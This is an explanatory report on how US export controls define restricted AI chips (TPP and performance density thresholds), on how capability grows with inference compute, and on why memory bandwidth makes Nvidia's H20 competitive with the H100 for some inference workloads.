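# Export controls on inference hardware when deployment compute drives capability

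## What do chip export controls restrict, and what is inference?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. It aimed to hold back Chinese work on advanced AI, especially work with military uses. Officials defined which chips count as powerful using a formula based mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic. AI companies have since come to use a far larger share of their computing power for running their models rather than building them, and the formula may not suit both jobs equally well.

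### Training, inference and the chips that do both

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, such as a mathematics problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call these answers rollouts.

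Inference is running a model after training has fixed its parameters. The model takes in a prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step an AI agent takes on a task. A model writes rollouts the same way it writes an answer for a customer, but by convention rollouts count as part of training because their purpose is to change the parameters.

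Training and inference make different demands on a data centre. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, all working on the same parameters. The chips must repeatedly combine their results before continuing, so slow connections between them hold up the whole group. Inference is easier to split up. One copy of a model may fit on a single chip or need a few dozen, and separate copies can answer different customers' questions without being connected to each other.

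Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia, such as the A100 and the H100. The processor fetches the numbers from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside it. Bandwidth is how much data the processor can fetch from memory each second. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that a fast processor sits idle much of the time if its memory is slow. CSIS also cites an industry analyst's estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

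A company can use accelerators without owning them. Cloud providers install them in data centres and rent them out, often by the hour. The customer sends programs and data over the internet, the chips run the programs, and the results come back the same way. Export control law was built around goods that cross borders, but rented chips stay where they are. This allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not import.

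### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on chips. It keeps the Commerce Control List, a list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and gives each entry a code. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Each entry describes a product by its technical properties and sets out the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. If a chip fits the description and is going to one of those destinations, the seller must apply for a licence, whether or not anyone has shown that the buyer means harm.

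The outcome of a licence application depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. BIS adopted this policy in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200. A presumption of approval applies to destinations where the main worry is that someone will pass the goods on. A licence requirement can therefore amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork, and readers cannot tell which from the control list alone.

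Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually treats Macau, which is Chinese territory, the same way. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the second of BIS's two main chip rules, applied the presumption of denial to D:5 countries and Macau. Under this rule, the licence requirement also depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, not just where the chips are delivered, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

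Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so these controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in the United States. Nvidia, for example, designs its GPUs in California and has the Taiwanese company TSMC make them. BIS reaches such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain foreign-made goods as if they were American. The version written for AI chips in 2022 had two tests. First, the chip had to be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment was such a product. Second, the seller had to know that the chip, or a device containing it, was going to China. In practice, nearly all advanced chips meet the first test because every leading chip factory depends on US equipment. The rule is much harder to enforce inside China, and CSIS expects rules like this to mainly affect American and allied companies,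 which have a lot to lose if US authorities catch them breaking the rules.

### From the first rule to the second

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), controlled a chip under 3A090 if it met both of two thresholds. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Second, it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The rule expressly excluded connections to a chip's working memory from that figure. These thresholds are better suited to restricting large training runs, which need fast chips and fast links between them, than to restricting inference, where memory often matters more than the links.

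The communication test was also easy to design around. Nvidia made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold. The A800 did arithmetic at the same speed as the A100, which BIS had just restricted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS concluded that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the communication test in October 2023.

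Two measures took its place. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which tidies up the speed calculation of the first rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. For the H100, that is about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

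Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting the speed for shorter numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gets a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits. If the formula gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS also bases TPP on the speed for ordinary, dense grids of numbers, not the often-advertised higher speeds that some chips reach when many of the numbers in a grid are zero ("sparse" operations).

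The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The area counts only if the factory used non-planar transistors, a modern type. BIS added this measure because buyers could get around a limit on speed alone by replacing one large chip with several small ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of a little under 4,000, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could run the four together. But the parts would have the same performance density as the whole chip, so a density limit would still apply to them.

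Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the stricter tier of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. For China that means a presumption of denial. A second tier covers chips somewhat below those lines: TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. For these the exporter could notify BIS in advance and go ahead if officials raised no objection within 25 days. Chips for ordinary consumers, such as graphics cards for games, got gentler treatment. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, applied the new limits to chips then in use:

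| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Position for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Presumption of denial |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Presumption of denial, on TPP alone |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Presumption of denial |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Presumption of denial, because of its density |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Advance notice to BIS |
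| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Outside 3A090 |

Both of the stricter limits are set just below the A100, a chip from 2020. Goujon and Kleinhans note that the A100 has a density of 6.04, against a limit of 5.92. Its TPP is also just over the limit. The limits therefore reflect a judgement that the A100 was too good to sell to China but that something noticeably worse was not. BIS used thresholds because it wanted to restrict the most advanced chips without cutting American companies off from the rest of the Chinese market.

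### Was the aim to stop training or use?

In 2022 BIS justified the first rule mainly by how China might use advanced computing. The uses it cited include faster military decisions, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, nuclear weapons design and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Some of these involve conventional simulation on supercomputers. Where AI is involved, training is a step toward the harm, which arises when someone runs the system.

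A year later, the emphasis had moved to training. The section of the 2023 rule that introduces the new limits is headed "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" ("ICs" are integrated circuits, or chips). BIS explained the second tier as a way to cover weaker chips that a well-funded organisation could still use to train large AI systems. When it invited suggestions for refining its exemption for chips made for uses outside data centres, it again named their use in training large-scale AI systems as its concern. This suggests that officials had training in mind when they judged whether a chip was harmless.

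The controls were about inference as well as training. In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of China's wish to use advanced chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment means inference. The law doesn't distinguish between the two uses, because a licence requirement applies to the chip whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Keeping an H100 out of China therefore prevents its use there for either purpose. CSIS accordingly describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as restrictions on chips for both training and inference.

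BIS seems to have worried about use and chosen training as the place to intervene. That was reasonable at the time, because training a frontier model, one among the most capable of its day, took a large number of the best chips in one place, and a country that could not train such a model would have nothing comparable of its own to run. The rules reflect the priority on training more in how they sort chips into forbidden and permitted than in what they forbid. TPP counts multiplications, and performance density counts them per square millimetre. Neither accounts for how much memory a chip has or how fast the chip can read that memory, and BIS did not restrict HBM as a separate product for China as a whole until December 2024.

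A chip can therefore be slow by the legal measure and still have excellent memory. In November 2023, within weeks of the second rule, Nvidia announced such a chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which the Congressional Research Service describes as optimised for inference and memory bandwidth. Whether such a chip matters depends on how much an AI developer can gain from computing power used to run models. If the gain is small, a limit designed around training clusters still restricts most of the hardware that matters, but if it is large, the limit may be letting through the hardware that China needs most.

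## How much does capability depend on the compute used to run a model?

A developer can get better results from a model by using more computing power, or compute, while it runs. Researchers call this inference scaling. The extra compute can let the model work longer on one task, or let more copies of it work at the same time. It can also contribute to training, because developers now train models partly on text that models have written.

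### More compute on each task

A model does a similar amount of arithmetic for every token it handles. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximation of two operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token therefore needs about 2 trillion operations per token, or about 10^15 for a 500-token answer. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises roughly a hundredfold.

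Since 2024, developers have trained models to use those extra tokens well. Before answering, a model works through the problem in writing, trying an approach, checking its steps and going back when one fails. An agent does the same for longer, and also runs programs and reads the error messages. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites studies suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

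Another way to spend compute on a task is to have the model attempt it many times, which researchers call repeated sampling. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
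| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is a tenth as likely to succeed on each try needs about ten times as many tries to reach the same overall chance of success. More tries don't help a model that has no chance of succeeding. This estimate also assumes that tries are independent, but in practice they are less so because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

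The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is right, but someone still has to identify it. With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries produce at least one right answer 63% of the time, but a user who picks one of the 100 at random is right only 1% of the time. A program can find the right answer if the task is to write software that passes a set of tests or a proof that a computer can check, but no such program exists for most medical advice or business plans. Taking the most common answer helps if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, which is unlikely when it is right only 1% of the time.

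The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the most careful recent test of how capability depends on inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran five benchmarks on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, far more than most published tests allow. When the text grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer.

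| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
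| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The margins of error on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software results look poor mainly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research programme, starts the comparison at 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet multiplying it by more than 600 did almost nothing.

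On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates how useful the models would be in practice, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, while a user without an answer key has to choose one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench the models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. In a small pilot, using a second model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

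Long tasks need large token budgets simply because there is more to do, so a cap on tokens limits what even a very capable model can do on them. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work takes billions. One AISI test is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

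The returns diminish, though. AISI found in its work on hacking tasks that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times the tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning. A developer with somewhat more compute than a rival therefore gets only slightly better results per task, while one with 30 times more has a real advantage.

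### More copies at work at once

Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run millions of copies of it. Running more copies leaves less compute for each one to reason. If a data centre can run a million copies that each reason briefly, it can run only 10,000 that each use 100 times as many tokens.

Running more copies of a model on separate tasks gets more done but doesn't make any one task easier. This helps a company answering customers or a security agency searching software for flaws a great deal, but does little for someone with one hard problem. Using many copies on a single problem requires splitting it up, or letting each copy try it alone and keeping the best result. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them among several shorter ones. Splitting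 the tokens worked best on the question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model has to build on its own earlier steps, such as writing software.

Demand for copies of AI models is growing faster than the supply of chips to run them. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three to four times a year, while demand grows about tenfold, though they describe the comparison as difficult. Improvements in hardware and software for this kind of work can also make capacity grow faster than raw computing speed, which is close to what the US limits measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6 times.

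### Inference inside training

Training now includes a lot of inference, because reinforcement learning needs rollouts, which are the model's own attempts at a problem. Developers generate them by repeated sampling, then use the successes to train the model. This requires the model to solve the problem at least occasionally. If it does so once in 100 tries, the developer needs hundreds of rollouts to get a few successes.

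The developer runs the rollouts once, and users then need less compute each time they use the model. Suppose training raises the chance of success on some kind of problem from 1% to 30%. By the formula above, a user who wants a 95% chance of at least one right answer would need 299 tries before the training and nine after it.

Developers also use inference to make training text, known as synthetic data. Ord describes a method for mathematics and programming in which a developer has a strong reasoning model write many proofs or programs, checks them automatically, and adds the good ones to the next model's training text. Where answers can't be checked automatically, a developer can still have a model write many essays, revise them several times, and keep the best. Models can also filter out the worst existing human text. All of these methods use inference, and the quality of the resulting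 data depends on the quality of the model.

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and guesses which moves are good and who will win.
2. A search program calls the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The network and the search together play much better than the network alone.
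3. The combined system plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. The developers train the network to predict the moves that the search chose and who won, which makes its first guesses better.
5. The improved network goes back into the search, and the loop starts again.

After 40 days of training, the system with search had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, and used a tiny fraction of the compute per move. So most of the strength that the developers had gained from search during training stayed in the network. Using search during play added about 2,100 points.

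Ord thinks developers could do something similar with language models by letting a model reason at length, training a new version to reach the same conclusions without the reasoning, and repeating the process. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Ord says the method might stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

A developer can also distil a competitor's model, so that the inference runs on the competitor's chips. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. A company short of chips can get good training data this way, as long as it has access to a better model than its own.

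### Ord's two scenarios

Ord argues that policy should depend on where the extra inference goes. If most of it goes into deployment, the cost moves from the developer, who pays for training once, to the users, who pay each time they run the model. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose parameters are public, would then also need the chips to run it at length. The first systems able to match people at a job might initially cost more than the people, which would give governments and researchers some time to study the systems before they spread.

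Deployment also undermines rules that rely on the compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below the European threshold. If its users spend 10,000 times the normal inference compute on a task, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations and run normally. The regulator could try to count inference too, but would then be regulating how people use a model, which is much harder to observe than training. Models can also be deployed across many smaller data centres, so governments learn less from watching the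 biggest ones.

If the developer uses the extra inference in training instead, the developer pays for it and the finished model is cheap to run, so a stolen copy becomes valuable again. Progress could also speed up without outsiders noticing, since a lab can repeat the loop of reasoning and distillation for months without releasing anything. Ord notes that the European rules require oversight of such a model only once the company deploys it.

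Ord does not discuss export controls, but their effect also differs between the two scenarios. A shortage of chips for deployment limits how many people can use a model and how much compute it can use for each of them, whereas a shortage of chips for rollouts and synthetic data makes the next model worse for everyone, including users who need only short answers. Ord separates the two scenarios for clarity and expects a mixture in practice, so the effect of controls depends on how developers divide their chips between these uses.

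### How the labs divide their compute

Ord gives a simple way to compare training with use. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the pre-training data, d the number of questions that users ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. Leaving out constant factors:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Pre-training comes before post-training, which covers later stages such as reinforcement learning. Ord's round figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10^13 tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. At that rate, the model's answers add up to as many tokens as its pre-training data after about 10 billion questions. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, by the approximations that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, so answering users overtakes pre-training in compute after about 30 billion questions. If reasoning makes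 each answer ten times longer, that happens after about 3 billion.

That comparison concerns a single finished model, but companies also spend heavily on experiments, models they never release and synthetic data. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed their shares, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

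Epoch AI has put together the clearest split between developing models and serving users:

| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for serving users | Serving users as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

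The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. OpenAI's accounts suggest a similar pattern. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported them, from audited documents that the Financial Times verified. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and had a "cost of revenue" of $7.5 billion, which is probably largely the cost of serving users. In 2024, research and development cost $7.81 billion and the cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. The cost of revenue therefore rose from about 25% to 28% of the two combined. Neither category is compute alone, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a sudden shift in spending from developing models to serving them.

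Newer figures are larger but don't separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The investment research company Sacra points out that the prospectus combines the two uses. Epoch AI's total for the third quarter, nearly $10 billion, also combines them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips each leading lab uses but doesn't divide them by purpose either.

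These accounts divide spending by purpose, which is a poor guide to what the chips do. Generating rollouts and synthetic data and running agents for a lab's own researchers are all inference, but they normally count as research. Inference must therefore be a larger share of Anthropic's computing than the 40% in the table, though nobody outside the company can say how much larger. Denain and Wu mention synthetic data and the heavy use of inference in reinforcement learning, but do not estimate how much compute either takes. These uses of inference may be growing fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Of the three routes, inference inside training is the hardest to measure and possibly the most important for a developer trying to catch up.

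### Where the trained model sets the ceiling

Ord warned in 2025 that extra inference compute would not make up for a weak model, because most methods reach a plateau beyond which more compute does not help. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute would probably waste most of it. Moving the plateau took research, but Ord saw that this research was progressing quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

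The 2026 results support both points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models McFadyen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. In the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it ran out of tokens. But on TerminalBench all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and so were all ten models AISI tested on its shorter hacking exercises. In these areas, the plateau is now beyond the budgets most people would pay for.

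Newer models also did more with the same allowance. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, and on most of those benchmarks the improvement was mainly on the harder tasks. Some of that improvement presumably comes from training on rollouts and synthetic data, so earlier inference can help produce a better model.

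AISI's estimates for hacking tasks allow a direct comparison between a better model and a bigger budget. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model could do longer tasks than the frontier model could on the small budget. The larger budget let the frontier model do tasks about seven times as long. AISI had earlier found that task length doubled every 4.7 months with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, better models would take about 13 months to deliver the same gain, though the newest models have been ahead of the trend. For this kind of work, then, a developer about a year behind could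 catch up by using roughly 20 times the inference compute, as long as the leader did not also use more. If both use the large budget, the frontier model is again more than three times ahead.

Hacking is close to the best case for inference scaling because the tasks are long and the model can check whether an attack worked. Much of programming is similar, as is mathematics when a computer can check the proof. In these fields, what a developer can achieve depends heavily on its supply of compute for running models, provided its model is good enough to succeed occasionally. In medical advice, a model gets close to its best performance with a few thousand tokens, so further improvement has to come from a better model.

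## What makes a chip good at inference?

To run a language model, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and multiplies by them. The slower of these two steps limits its speed. TPP measures only the multiplying, which is usually the slower step when the model processes a prompt. When the model writes an answer, reading from memory is usually slower.

### Prefill and decode

In the first phase of inference, prefill, the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to every token. In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill resembles training,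 which also processes many tokens at once, but that GPUs are inefficient at decode.

During prefill the chip also builds a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so far. The cache saves the chip from recomputing these results for every new token, but the chip has to read the whole cache each time, and the cache grows as the answer gets longer.

The two phases differ in how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it reads. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each, so that the model fills 70 GB. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, which gives:

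operations per byte read = 2 × number of tokens handled together

A 7,000-token prompt needs 14,000 operations for every byte of parameters. Writing an answer for one user needs two.

A chip has a ratio of its own: its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, which is how many operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates this for the H20 and the H100:

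- H20: 296 trillion operations a second ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes a second = 74
- H100: 1,979 trillion operations a second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes a second = about 590

A job is limited by arithmetic if it needs more operations per byte than the chip's ratio, and by bandwidth if it needs fewer. Prefill needs far more than either chip's ratio, and decode for a single user needs far fewer. The speeds here are for dense 8-bit arithmetic, and the H100's is half the sparse figure Nvidia advertises.

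### One user

The H20 belongs to the same generation of chips as the H100. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 against 15,832, but gave it more memory (96 GB against 80 GB) and more bandwidth. For one user, and ignoring the cache, the highest possible writing speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

- H20: 4,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second
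- H100: 3,350 GB per second ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports the same result for the H100. For each token, the chip takes 21 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its processor is idle more than 99% of the time. The H20 is 19% faster at this task, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

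Another pair of Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H200, shows the effect of memory alone. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes that they contain the same processor, and that the H200 is better at inference because it has more and newer HBM. The H200's bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes (TB) a second raises the limit for the 70 GB model to 69 tokens a second, but its TPP is the same as the H100's.

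Real systems are slower than these upper limits. Liu mentions measurements in which fast chips serving one user reached about 27% of the theoretical speed, because starting each small step of the calculation also takes time. Splitting a model across several chips speeds up the answer because the chips read their parts at the same time, but communication between them adds delays.

Speed for a single user matters most for long reasoning. At the limits above, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 15 minutes on an H20 and 17 on an H100. An agent must finish each step before starting the next, so a provider cannot make it finish much sooner by adding more chips of the same kind, even thousands of them.

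### Many users at once

A chip that serves one user at a time leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Providers therefore process many users' next tokens together, which is called batching. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so it performs four operations per byte for two users and 20 for ten. Additional users add almost no processing time until arithmetic becomes the limit.

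That happens at 74 ÷ 2 = 37 users for the H20 and at about 295 for the H100. The table shows the most tokens per second that each chip could generate across all its users, again ignoring the cache.

| Users at once | H20 | H100 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | H20 19% faster |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 | H20 19% faster |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 | Equal |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 | H100 2.3 times as fast |
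| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 | H100 6.7 times as fast |

The H20 reaches its maximum total speed for generating text at 37 users, so each additional user slows down everyone else. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users, and its lead grows until it equals the H100's full advantage in arithmetic speed. Storing the model at 16 bits instead of 8 would not change these results, because each parameter would take twice as long to read and both chips would do arithmetic at half the speed.

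### Long texts favour memory

The table leaves out the key-value cache, which batching does not help with. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that users share the model's parameters but each has a cache of their own, so the chip has to read every cache separately. Its size is:

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

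For each token, a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in every key-value head. A head is a part of a layer that uses information from earlier text. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At 8 bits per number, that comes to about 160 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 GB and one of 128,000 tokens about 20 GB.

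This limits the batch in two ways, the first of which is space. An H100 has 10 GB left after loading the 70 GB model, enough for seven conversations of 8,000 tokens. An H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 20 such conversations or for one agent with a 128,000-token history, which would not fit on the H100. To serve hundreds of users, a provider has to spread the model over several chips to make more room for caches.

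The other limit is the time it takes to read the caches. On an H20, the arithmetic for one user's next token takes about 0.47 milliseconds. In that time the chip can read 1.9 GB, the cache of a conversation of about 12,000 tokens. In longer conversations, reading a user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, so bandwidth remains the limit however many users there are. On an H100, the threshold is about 1,500 tokens because its arithmetic is much faster. (Looking back over the text also takes some arithmetic, which raises the H20's threshold a little.) With long conversations, bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is again faster by the same 19%. Agents and reasoning models often work with texts of this length.

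Model designers can change these limits. DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention to compress the cache. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that this shrinks the cache by over 90% and makes arithmetic the limit again for short and medium-length texts. That change helps the H100 more than the H20.

Another common design, the mixture of experts, helps the H20. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Liu analyses a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token, choosing 8 of 256 experts in most layers. The chance that at least one of B users needs a given expert is:

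1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

With 64 users this is 87%, so the chips read nearly the whole model at every step but use only a small part of it in the arithmetic for each user. Liu calculates that on a group of 16 H20s, arithmetic would take longer than reading the parameters only at about 225 users, each with a text of about 8,000 tokens. One common way of dividing the work runs out of space for caches at about 70 users, so the group can't serve that many. Another way has room for about 644, and on Liu's figures arithmetic would become slower than memory well before that space ran out. Liu calculated these limits from the chips' specifications and has not yet tested them by measuring the model's speed.

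### Is the H20 really 20% faster?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that the United States should stop sales of the H20 to China, partly because it was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Before mass production of the H20 had begun, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it was "over 20% faster". Somala also uses the figure and adds that it applies to small batches.

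The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so the claim is about right when bandwidth is the limit, which happens when a model is writing for few users or working with long texts. It is wrong for prefill, where a 7,000-token prompt takes the H20 at least 3.3 seconds and the H100 half a second. It is also wrong for a busy service with short conversations, where the H100 can be several times faster.

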